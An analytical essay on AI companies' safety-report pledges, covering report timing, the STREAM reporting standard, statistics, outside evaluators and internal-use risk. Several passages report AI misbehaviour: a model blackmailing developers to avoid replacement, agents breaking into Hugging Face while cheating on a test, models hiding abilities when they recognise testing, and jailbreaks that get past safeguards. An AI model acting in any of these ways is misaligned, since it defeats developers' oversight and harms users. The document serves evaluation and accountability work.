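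He is right about the wording. The company never accepted a deadline, and a report that comes out three weeks after a release is still a report on that release. Transformer declared the promise broken in the week of the launch, which was too soon unless one assumes the report was due on launch day.

But if the companies could take as long as they liked, no company could ever break the promise, since it could always say that the report was coming next year. Even a literal reader has to accept some limit, which leads to the reasonable-time reading. Stein-Perlman's point about internal use doesn't justify publishing late either, because if the main risk comes before the public release, that is a reason to publish earlier.

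A better practical argument for a short delay is that a strict launch-day deadline might lead a company to rush its tests, or to take safety staff away from more urgent work to finish a document. Allowing a fixed month after launch would reduce that pressure. A company that wanted a month could have asked for one in the pledge, or announced it afterwards as its policy, and readers would then have known when to expect the report. PauseAI UK asked Google for a timeline of this kind.

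On the other side, critics can cite the introduction to the White House document, which describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and to publish the test results. The administration wrote that passage, so it can't set a deadline for the companies. But it is a good guide to the purpose of their promise, because the White House went on to describe the commitments as underscoring the introduction's principles, including safety. The companies' own acknowledgement about what users should understand supports the same reading and is harder for them to disown.

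The mention in commitment six of testing a model's "fitness for deployment" describes what goes into a report, so it doesn't set a publication date. But a company that used test results to approve a launch can hardly say it had no results to publish that day.

A late report therefore has two possible explanations, both unflattering, which Bankston set out when Google's card appeared in April 2025. Either Google had not finished safety testing before the release, or it had finished and was holding back the results until it released the model to all users. Google had already told Nolan and Kahn that it tested the model before release. If so, it only had to write and approve the report, and it chose how quickly to do that.

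PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* distinguishes between breaking the words of a promise and defeating its purpose. PauseAI wrote that Google's late report violated the "spirit" of its Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, while Google's silence about government testers "explicitly" broke the commitment to explain how outsiders were involved. The distinction is sound, but a late report gives reason to suspect that a company skipped the assessment and doesn't prove it, because the company could have assessed the model in February, deployed it in March and published in April.

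Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate", and later told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It has a case on the narrow point that the pledge set no date for the report. But people still used a powerful model for weeks without information that Google had agreed they should have. The pledge is mainly useful for informing people during a model's first weeks, so it is worth much less if the report comes at the end of them.

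### A decision procedure

A reader can work through a new release in seven steps. "Reporting delay" means the number of days between first public access to a model and publication of its safety results.

1. **Can the general public use the model, free or for a fee?** If no, no report is due yet. If yes, write down the first date on which they could.
2. **Has the developer changed what the model can do since its last full report, through training, tools or extra computing power?** If no, the old report still covers it. If yes, or if there is no earlier report, continue.
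3. **On the date from step 1, was the model more powerful overall than every other released model?** Use the developer's launch claims and public rankings. For a company that signed in September 2023, compare the model with the best one that the company itself has produced. If yes, the developer owes a report with the four contents of commitment six, so go to step 5. If no, continue.
4. **Did the model at least match the most advanced ones, and did the developer sign in Seoul?** If yes, the developer owes a public account of its capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. If no, these pledges do not require a report, though the law or the company's own policy might.
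5. **Were the safety results public on the date from step 1?** If yes, the report was on time on any reading. If no, continue.
6. **Has the developer published them since?** If yes, count the reporting delay. A delay of a few weeks defeats the purpose of the promise for those weeks but probably doesn't break its words. If no, continue.
7. **Has the developer declared the model generally available, replaced it or withdrawn it?** If yes, a reasonable time has run out and the developer has broken its promise. If no, ask the developer for a publication date.

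Step 3 will cause the most arguments. If the launch claims and the rankings conflict, calling the case doubtful is fairer than picking whichever source gives the preferred answer.

### One release, three answers

Larkfield is an invented company that signed the White House commitments in July 2023. On 1 March it releases a new model, Wren Experimental, which anyone can use for free. Wren immediately tops the public rankings, and Larkfield advertises this result. The company publishes its safety report on 31 March and declares the model generally available on 15 June.

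The first three steps are easy. The public can use Wren, it is a new model, and both the rankings and Larkfield's own advertising put it ahead of everything else. The word "experimental" makes no difference to any of those answers. At step 5 there were no safety results on 1 March, and at step 6 there is now a report, with a reporting delay of 30 days. Larkfield's critics and defenders can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the report was late:

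| Reading | When the report was due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First public access | 1 March | 30 days late |
| General availability | 15 June | 76 days early |
| A reasonable time | No fixed date | Depends on the reason for the delay |

Under the last interpretation, readers need to know what Larkfield was doing in March. If it had finished its tests in February, it only had to write up the results, and a month is hard to justify for a model that so many people were already using. If it was still running the tests, the month is easier to understand, but Larkfield had released the model before it knew the results, which is a more serious failing than a late report. The report should give the dates of the tests so that readers can tell which happened.

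Suppose Larkfield replaces Wren with another experimental model on 21 March. The report on Wren then comes out ten days after its users have moved to the new model. Under the general-availability reading, Larkfield never owed a report on Wren, and it could keep replacing one experimental model with another indefinitely without owing any reports.

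## What the safety part of a report should contain

To judge whether a company's safety conclusion is right, readers need to know what the company tested, how hard it tried, how the model scored, and what score would have changed the company's mind. A company could leave all of this out and still cover every item on the White House's list of contents in a single page. For example, it could write that it had tested the model for help with biological weapons, found nothing alarming and gone ahead with the release.

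No single checklist covers all of this. The most detailed, STREAM, covers only tests for chemical and biological risks, though most of its advice also applies to tests for other risks.

### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed "a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors included staff from METR, Stanford University, the biosecurity group SecureBio and GovAI, an AI governance think tank. The three lead authors separately expanded an older checklist by Luca Righetti, one of the eight, and then merged their drafts. Next, 23 outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented. Five people also graded two real model reports with a near-final version, so that the group could reword any criteria the graders interpreted differently.

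The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer has to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What danger the test is about, which results would count for or against it, and an example question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of the questions, where the answer key came from, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to get the model's best performance |
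| Performance | 3 | The scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baselines | 5 | How people scored on the same test, or why there is no human score and what to compare with instead |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have overturned it, a forecast, the time allowed for review, and any disagreements |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

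On each criterion, a report gets half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point for adding all or most of the further details. For the number of questions, the minimum is to state how many the model faced. If those came from a longer test, full credit also requires the length of the original and how the developer chose the subset. Information published elsewhere doesn't count, because readers should find the evidence in one place. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it gets less than full marks on any applicable criterion. This is a severe standard. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found seven criteria that none of three leading reports from spring 2025 had met even partially.

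A STREAM grade measures only how well a developer described its tests, so a good grade is no evidence that the model is safe. A developer could get full marks for a frank account of a bad test on a dangerous model. The standard also leaves out red teaming and trials with human participants, and has no criterion on deception. GovAI's page for *STREAM (ChemBio)* listed no later version in January 2026. More general guidance has appeared since, including *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for AI tests of any kind, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST.

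### The version tested

Developers often continue training a model while it is being tested, so the scores may come from a version that is never released. A report should identify each version tested and indicate whether it is the one released. If it isn't, the developer should estimate how far the two differ in ability.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gave results for the versions that customers were using at the time. A month later, the company's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described tests on "a near-final release checkpoint", a copy of the model saved shortly before it was finished. Testing a near-final copy is reasonable, but unless the developer also explains what changed afterwards, readers can't conclude that the released model would get the same scores.

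### The harm feared, and how the test bears on it

STREAM requires the developer to describe who might misuse the model, how, and which of the model's abilities would help them. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a small group with no more than undergraduate science and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen. The group's main obstacle is laboratory technique, so the developer tests whether the model can troubleshoot experiments. Given this description, a reader can object that the test covers the wrong techniques, or that the group might hire a technician.

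A sample question is often the quickest way to show what a test measures. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions", but Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps, which are very different abilities. A developer can black out the name of a virus in a sample question and still show how hard the question is.

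If the developer doesn't explain how test scores relate to real-world harm, a high score might mean that the model is dangerous or only that it is good at biology exams.

### Tasks and scoring

Small changes to a test can hide a real difference between models. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer per question. Both scored 59%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have thought the newer model was no better at virology. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder format that required models to find every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% in this format and o1 scored 35%.

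The developer should therefore give the number and format of the questions, the scoring rule, and any departure from the designer's method. For written answers, it should also describe the grading. Human graders need relevant expertise and should not know whether a person or a model wrote each answer. Many developers now use another AI model as the grader, which is cheaper but introduces other errors, such as favouring models from its own family. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments including the UK and the US, recommends checking such graders against human judgements on a representative sample. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects poor knowledge or a grader that rejected correct answers for using the wrong units.

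### Elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to do its best in a test, for instance with better prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. It can matter more than the difference between one model and the next. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives two examples. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, then allowed the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and one result rose from 5% to 100%.

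Computing power has a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Performance rose by roughly the same amount each time the computing budget was multiplied by a given factor, and the institute saw no plateau. A score on such a test therefore depends partly on how much computing power the tester allowed.

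A report should list the prompts, tools, extra training, number of attempts and computing limits used in testing, along with the staff time spent improving the setup. Without these details, a low score shows only that the model failed under unknown conditions, not that it lacks the ability, which is usually what the developer wants to claim.

### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that developers should publish results from both before and after adding safeguards, because the two measure different things.

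Readers need test results with safeguards to judge how likely the protections are to fail. They also need results without safeguards to judge how much harm could follow if an attacker bypassed them with a clever prompt (a jailbreak), retrained the model to stop refusing, or stole a copy. A weak model may also seem safe even with poor safeguards, and the developer may then put the same safeguards on a much stronger successor.

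Bowen and colleagues tried the idea on four models. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone making a chemical weapon might send, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
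| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying if only knowledge is measured, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. The experiment is a demonstration rather than a safety assessment. Bowen and colleagues used the public versions of the models because they had no access to versions without safeguards, and they call their cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance arbitrary. The result still supports publishing both numbers, since neither alone would have shown that GPT-4o combined knowledge with willingness.

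Removing safeguards can also damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. A developer that publishes only the "unsafeguarded" score might therefore understate the model's ability. It should publish both scores and treat the higher one as the better estimate.

### Human and earlier-model baselines

A score of 60% means little until the reader knows how others score on the same test. For most dangerous abilities, the natural comparison is with human experts, because the fear is that a model will give a novice an expert's help. The developer should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, the time and tools they had, and whether they were paid to do well. An expert who rushes through 100 questions unpaid will score below their ability, which will make the model look more dangerous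 than it is.

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on six chemical and biological tests and compared its scores only with those of Google's earlier models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is rough because one of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, but it gives a very different impression of the model than knowing only that it did somewhat better than the last Gemini.

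Comparisons with earlier models show how fast an ability is growing. On their own they can mislead, because each model may be only slightly better than the last while the series as a whole passes expert level. Readers need a human baseline, or a good substitute, to judge how dangerous a score is.

### Statistical uncertainty

Any test uses a sample of the questions the developer could have asked, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share answered correctly and *n* is the number of questions.

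The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated. If several concern the same experiment, a model that misunderstands the experiment will get them all wrong, so the test contains less information than its length suggests. Anthropic found that allowing for this could more than triple the standard error on popular tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula also usually makes the interval much too narrow on small, specialised tests, and warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. For example, if a model gets none of 33 questions right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain, while a better method gives about 0% to 10%.

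The developer should publish the interval, the method and the number of runs. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a model is really better than its predecessor or below a threshold. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100. Their intervals overlap, so the second may be no better. Anthropic recommends comparing models question by question, which can sometimes detect a real difference even when the intervals overlap.

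### The threshold, and the result that would have crossed it

Safety frameworks usually describe a capability threshold in words, such as "meaningful help to a novice". The developer has to explain how it uses numerical test scores to decide whether a model has reached that threshold, and preferably commit to that method before it sees the results.

STREAM distinguishes between a score low enough to rule an ability out and a score high enough to rule it in, which may be different numbers. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert laboratory skills, because even science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score is only a reason for further tests. The developer must also say what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion and, for full credit, whether it registered that answer in advance, publicly or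 with a credible outsider.

Stein-Perlman finds the reports weakest here. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Yet o3 had matched or beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests reported and nearly reached the ceiling of the fourth. OpenAI didn't explain why these scores put the model just below the threshold.

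Registration in advance also makes it harder for developers to change the rules quietly. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that one biology test was too easy and could no longer rule out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, it then reported for Claude 4 that its models were below the threshold on that test, without mentioning its earlier view. There may have been a good reason, but readers had no way to know. If a developer never says what result would have crossed the line, readers can't tell whether any result would have.

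### A score of 46 against a line of 50

Suppose a developer decides that a score of 50% on a virology test would be cause for concern, then gives its new model the test's 100 questions. The model answers 46 correctly, and the developer reports that it is below the threshold.

The standard error is √(0.46 × 0.54/100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 56%. More cautious methods give almost the same range with 100 questions, and the 50% line is well inside it. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would get 46 or fewer right about one time in four by chance. The score is therefore compatible with a true success rate above or below the line.

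The developer could have ruled out 50% with this test only if the model had answered 40 or fewer questions correctly. At a score of 46%, it would have needed about 600 questions to rule it out. Asking the same 100 questions repeatedly would help less, because it averages out variation in the model's answers but not the luck in choosing the questions.

Other facts could move the result in either direction. Each row in this table is a separate possibility:

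| What the developer adds | What happens to the result |
|---|---|
| The model refused 12 questions, which counted as wrong | It got 46 of the 88 it attempted, or 52% |
| The questions came in groups about the same experiment, which doubled the standard error | The interval widens to about 26% to 66% |
| With a search tool and five attempts per question, the model got 63 right | The interval becomes about 54% to 72%, entirely above the line |
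| On 600 new, unrelated questions, with no refusals and the best available elicitation, it got 276 right | The score is still 46%, but the interval narrows to between 42% and just under 50% |

The result in the third row would be enough to rule against the model, if a user could recognise the correct answer among five. The result in the fourth would be enough to rule in its favour, but only on this test, because the developer still has to justify the line. If virologists average 38% on the same questions, a model that scores 46% already outperforms them, and a line of 50% looks too generous.

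Answering questions is also different from helping someone in a laboratory. Uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help, provide more direct evidence. But *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists laboratory trials with as few as eight and ten participants, which could detect only a very large effect. A bigger study of 57 novices found that AI made their answers about four times as accurate, but they worked on a computer rather than at a bench. Many specialists interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues doubted that such tasks are a good stand-in for real ones.

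### The release decision

The developer should explain which evidence mattered most and what it did as a result, such as releasing the model, delaying it or adding safeguards. It should also record serious disagreements among its staff. In STREAM's invented example, three of eight members of a safety team dispute the risk rating, an outside panel reviews their objections, and senior managers keep the rating but tighten monitoring.

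The report should also state how much time passed between the last test and the launch. McCaslin and colleagues point out that safety teams have sometimes had only days or hours to consider results. They also ask for a forecast of how much better the model might get over the next three to six months, since users often find ways to improve a model after release. If a report contains none of this, readers can't conclude that the tests influenced the decision to launch, even if the tests were excellent.

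### Tests of the safeguards

If a developer releases a model that it believes would be dangerous without safeguards, its case for release depends on those safeguards. The report should say who attacked the safeguards, with what methods, for how long, and how often the attacks succeeded. It should also say which safeguards were switched on during the attacks, because a filter may stop attacks that the model's own training does not.

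The report should include results for persistent attacks as well as the refusal rate for single requests. If a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who rephrases a request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer. Real attempts are not independent, since one trick may work every time and another never, so testers have to test persistent attacks directly and report the results separately. Without those results, a reader can conclude that the model refuses casual misuse, but not that it would stop a determined attacker.

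### Deception, and whether the model recognises a test

All of the tests so far are reliable only if the model does its best and behaves as it normally would. A model that can tell it is being tested might answer dangerous questions badly on purpose, or behave well only until its release.

Existing checklists offer little help with reporting tests of how a model tends to behave. STREAM doesn't cover these tests, and the international guidance on automated tests leaves them out. Some developers report them anyway, such as xAI, whose card for Grok 4 Fast has a section on "concerning propensities".

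The developer should describe the situations in which it looked for deception, what it counted as deception and how often it occurred. It should also report how often the model mentioned, in its answers or written reasoning, that it might be in a test, and whether its behaviour changed when testers made the situation more realistic. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks doesn't prove that it was unaware. But if the developer didn't look for signs of this awareness, readers can't assume that good behaviour in the tests will continue in ordinary use, and they have less reason to trust low scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

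Detail matters for alarming results as well. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post complained that Anthropic's report on Claude 4 had only a few lines about the widely publicised tests in which the model blackmailed developers who wanted to replace it. Anthropic later published a longer account of such behaviour.

### External evaluators

The report should name any outside evaluators and state which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were on, when they tested it, and whether they could see the model's reasoning. Without these details, "outside experts tested the model" could describe a month with an unrestricted version or an afternoon with the public one. The report should also state who paid the evaluators, whether they could publish without the developer's approval, and whether they agreed with the developer's conclusions. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship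 with the developer.

If no outsider was involved in the testing, the developer should say so, as the companies promised in Seoul. Without details of any outside tests, the reader can't treat them as an independent check.

### Limitations and redactions

A useful statement of limitations is specific enough to tell readers how far to trust a particular score, such as "We tested in English only, and a third of the questions concern techniques that an attacker would not need." "Evaluations are an emerging science" doesn't help, because it applies to every model report. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* says that common ways of analysing test results can depend on unstated assumptions, so a developer should state those too. Otherwise, readers are likely to apply the results more widely than the tests justify.

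Redactions need a similar explanation. For each omission, the developer should describe the kind of information it removed, why, and who has seen it. Otherwise the reader can't tell whether the developer withheld a test result or never ran the test. STREAM doesn't penalise a developer for withholding hazardous details if the developer has shared them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement about them in the report.

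### What developers have reason to withhold

Some details could help an attacker, such as test questions about weapons or a full record of successful jailbreaks, which others could use to repeat them. If test questions appear online, later models may also learn the answers in training and score well from memory rather than skill. ISED suggests that evaluators withhold a large share of their questions and describe how they wrote and checked them.

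The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the information from biological tests into three tiers. This table summarises the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*:

| Tier | Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, example tasks, how the evaluators analysed the results, main findings, full results on public tests, and limitations |
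| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Detailed threat models, detailed methods, full interpretation of the results, and elicitation techniques |
| 3 | Those responsible for the model's safety and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, and private sets of questions |

A finding that would normally be public may move to a more restricted tier if it reveals a weakness that people could exploit. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because outsiders need the details to check the claim, and there is less to hide if it is true. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

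The first tier would cover much of what STREAM requires. The two conflict over elicitation and interpretation, the parts a reader most needs to judge a claim of safety. The Forum acknowledges that many experts want elicitation techniques to be public, but its members did not reach a consensus. It suggests publishing general principles and the hours spent. That would help, although readers couldn't tell from the hours whether the elicitation was done well.

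### Whether secrecy hides weak tests

Critics worry that a developer can use the exception for dangerous information to conceal poor work. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer withheld the details of a test because they were sensitive or because the test was weak. Stein-Perlman argues that the companies' elicitation is mostly hidden and that the visible parts often look poor, though he does not accuse them of using security as a pretext. For example, on part of a test of AI research skills, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's testing, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman also calls his examples cherry-picked, since nobody can do a systematic analysis with public information. They show that weak testing happens, but not how common it is.

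McCaslin and colleagues point to other industries where companies used flawed or selective evidence to claim that their products were safe. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx. Something similar could happen even at an honest AI company, because its staff may have little reason to improve a test that nobody else will see.

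The best answer to this worry is confirmation from an outsider who has read the withheld material. The value of that confirmation depends on the outsider's access, expertise and independence, so a developer's statement that it "shared details with government partners" is much weaker evidence than a statement from the partners themselves.

The exception is also narrower than a developer might like. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and changed or dropped the criteria that seemed too sensitive to publish. The number of questions, the human baseline, the number of attempts and the confidence interval will rarely help anyone make a weapon, so security is a poor reason to omit them.

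## What outsiders can check, and what a late or thin report prevents

Suppose a developer reports, "We tested the model for help with biological weapons, and it stayed below our threshold." The developer may not have run the test, or may have run it carelessly. The score may not support the conclusion. Even if the statement is true, the developer may have broken its own policy, for instance by skipping a review that its safety framework requires before launch. Outsiders need different evidence to check each of these possibilities, and even a good report supplies only some of it.

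### Four checks

| What to check | With a detailed report | With ordinary access to the released model | From inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test | Only the developer's word | Nothing | Logs and records of the test |
| It ran the test well | Most of the method | Whether public tests give similar scores, or higher ones with more effort | The model without safeguards, the private questions and the full answers |
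| The result supports the conclusion | The whole argument, if the developer publishes its threshold and reasoning | Counterexamples | Evidence that the developer left out of the report |
| The developer followed its own policy | Publication dates, stated thresholds and announced safeguards | Whether some of those safeguards appear to work | Records of decisions, accounts from staff, and the monitoring of internal use |

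Readers can almost never confirm for themselves that a test took place. Dates, version names and the number of runs help a little, because a former employee or an outside evaluator could contradict them, which makes a false account riskier for the developer. A statement from someone who was present at the test is much better evidence.

Readers are best placed to check whether the result supports the conclusion, because this requires only the developer's reasoning, not access to the model. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared release documents from four companies and found them stronger where an outsider could follow the reasoning from a measured ability to a threshold, a safeguard and a decision. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 did well on this, giving steps that a reader can dispute. The company said it had not established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its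 threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but could not rule it out, and so released the model with stronger protections. OpenAI's scorecard for GPT-4o was easier to read, but Samadi warns that people may remember its overall "medium" risk rating and forget how the company arrived at it.

Passing a test is also weaker evidence if the developer used that test to decide what to fix during training, because the developer could have kept adjusting the model until it passed. The report should therefore list the tests the developer didn't use this way.

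METR (2026) carried out this kind of check on Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, which covered the company's models in general and was not tied to a launch. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. In its original review, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk itself may still have been low. METR had also seen more than the public had. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material that METR drew on from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report.

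Outsiders can partly check whether a company followed its policy by comparing the report with the framework in force on launch day. They can't see whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model, or what managers did when staff raised an alarm.

### Why testing the public version is a poor substitute

Outsiders can't fully make up for a thin report by testing the public model themselves, because its safeguards hide what it can do. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. An independent researcher with a paid account has to test with those safeguards in place.

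The released version of a model also changes. Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro within weeks of publishing its first model card, and a developer can alter a model's filters or standing instructions without changing its name. OpenAI warned in its o1 report that the finished product might perform differently from the near-final version it had tested. If an outsider's score differs from the developer's, the developer may have made a mistake, or the two may have tested different versions.

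Many of the most useful tests are private. The biosecurity group SecureBio keeps some of its tasks to itself and gives developers only summary scores on the rest, so that they can't train a model to pass. This makes its results more trustworthy but prevents anyone else from repeating them.

Finally, outsiders can't reconstruct what a company knew before release. Developers rarely publish the intermediate versions they tested. Even if an outsider runs the same test in June and gets the same score, that doesn't show the company had the score in March, when it approved the launch.

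### Does a sparse report make verification impossible?

Critics sometimes say that outsiders cannot verify developers' safety claims. They are right about the claim developers most want to make, that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Without the developer's results on an unrestricted version, a hundred failed attempts to get help with a pathogen prove little. Outsiders also cannot verify that the company ran its tests before launch or that anyone there considered the results.

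Outsiders can still disprove some claims, so "impossible" is too strong. If a developer says its safeguards are robust and a researcher gets past them within hours, the claim is false, however little the developer published. The researcher has also shown that the model has at least the ability it displayed. Outsiders can also rerun public benchmarks, and the UK AI Security Institute has measured how well models carry out simulated cyberattacks.

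Even a 200-page report would not let outsiders verify the developer's results, though the critics' claim implies it would, because the numbers still come from the developer. Samadi notes that "length can create its own opacity". A sparse report mainly prevents people from checking the developer's reasoning, which any expert could do by reading a fuller report. To verify the results behind that reasoning, someone outside the company needs access.

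### What delay costs

In a new model's first days, customers try it, journalists review it, and software companies start building on it. Even a report published on the morning of the launch comes too late for outsiders to object to the release, because the company has already made its decision. To give them that chance, the company would have to publish the report before deciding.

A launch-day report lets people act before they depend on the model. A bank can delay connecting the model to customer accounts. A biologist can point out that the tests missed an important technique, and a reporter can ask the company about the omission while the launch is still news. If the report comes three weeks later, the bank has to undo its integration work, and the reporter is probably covering another company's model.

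Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model held first place for a median of about seven weeks. A three-week delay in the report covers about 43% of that time (21 of 49 days), and the 30-day delay in the invented case of Larkfield would cover about 61%. About half of leading models lost first place sooner, so the same delay would have covered a larger share of their time at the top.

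The figure is a fair guide to how long a model has the attention of the experts and journalists most likely to examine it. It doesn't mean a report loses 43% of its value in three weeks, because people keep using a model after a rival overtakes it, and the model remains just as able to help with a weapon.

Delay matters even more if something goes wrong. If a model deletes a customer's files in the second week after launch, the customer will want to know whether the developer saw similar behaviour in testing. The customer can check this if the report came out at launch, but if it is still unpublished, the developer can decide what to disclose after it knows what happened. A thin report creates the same problem until someone adds the missing information.

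A late report is still worth publishing. Many businesses adopt a model months after launch, and researchers need the report's results as a baseline for the next model. If the developer gives the dates of its tests, outsiders can also work out whether it had the results at launch. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February report in May, which was too late to affect that report but could still affect the arguments Anthropic made in later ones.

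### The objection that launch is the wrong moment to watch

Some safety researchers, Stein-Perlman among them, think the public pays too much attention to launches, because most of the risk comes from internal use. The fullest version of the argument is Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gives three reasons why it isn't enough to test the final version shortly before release:

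- A model might cause serious harm inside the company long before then, for example by running copies of itself without permission or by tampering with the training of its successor.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.
- The model may recognise that it is in a test.

Apollo's main example is a July 2026 incident described in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's internal agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Testing the finished model could not have prevented the break-in, because it happened much earlier in development.

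Some models are never launched. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores from a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers: 62.8% for Model 2 and 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5. Anthropic's promises about public releases do not require it to publish anything about Model 2.

The objection is right about the gap, but that is a reason for more reporting, not weaker launch reports. Release creates its own dangers. Few employees of an AI company want to make a pathogen, but a model with hundreds of millions of users will probably reach someone who does. The companies also promised in 2023 to report on public releases, and if critics let that promise lapse because a different one would have been better, companies have less reason to keep the next one. A launch report also gives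 outsiders some information about internal risk, since staff have often been using the same model for weeks before release.

Companies' internal use of AI needs separate reports on a regular schedule. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a month-long assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carried out whether or not a launch was coming. Such reports can also be late. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July, a gap Mowshowitz considered quite long given how fast the field now moves.

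### Testing by governments and private evaluators

Evaluators with early access to a model can make checks that readers of its safety report can't, but for a long time few evaluators had that access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post, reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since.

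Government institutes don't need a developer's money, and they may be able to draw on classified knowledge about weapons. The US and UK institutes have also published results, including a joint report on o1. But government institutes usually depend on the developer's cooperation. TIME reported, for example, that the UK institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Governments may also keep their findings private, and then the public learns at most that an examination took place.

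Private evaluators have begun to set minimum conditions for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such groups, publishes a standard called AEF-1. SecureBio, which helped write it, explains how it applies the standard:

- **Access:** It asks for a version of the model without safety filters or safety training, and discloses which versions it received.
- **Money:** It may charge a company for the cost of the work, but never accepts funding that depends on the results.
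- **Control:** It chooses the methods and writes its own public report.
- **Redactions:** The developer sees the report first and can identify confidential information, but can't remove a finding because it is unfavourable. SecureBio discloses whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

An evaluator that follows these rules can't force a company to hand over an unrestricted model, but it will tell readers if it lacked the access it needed.

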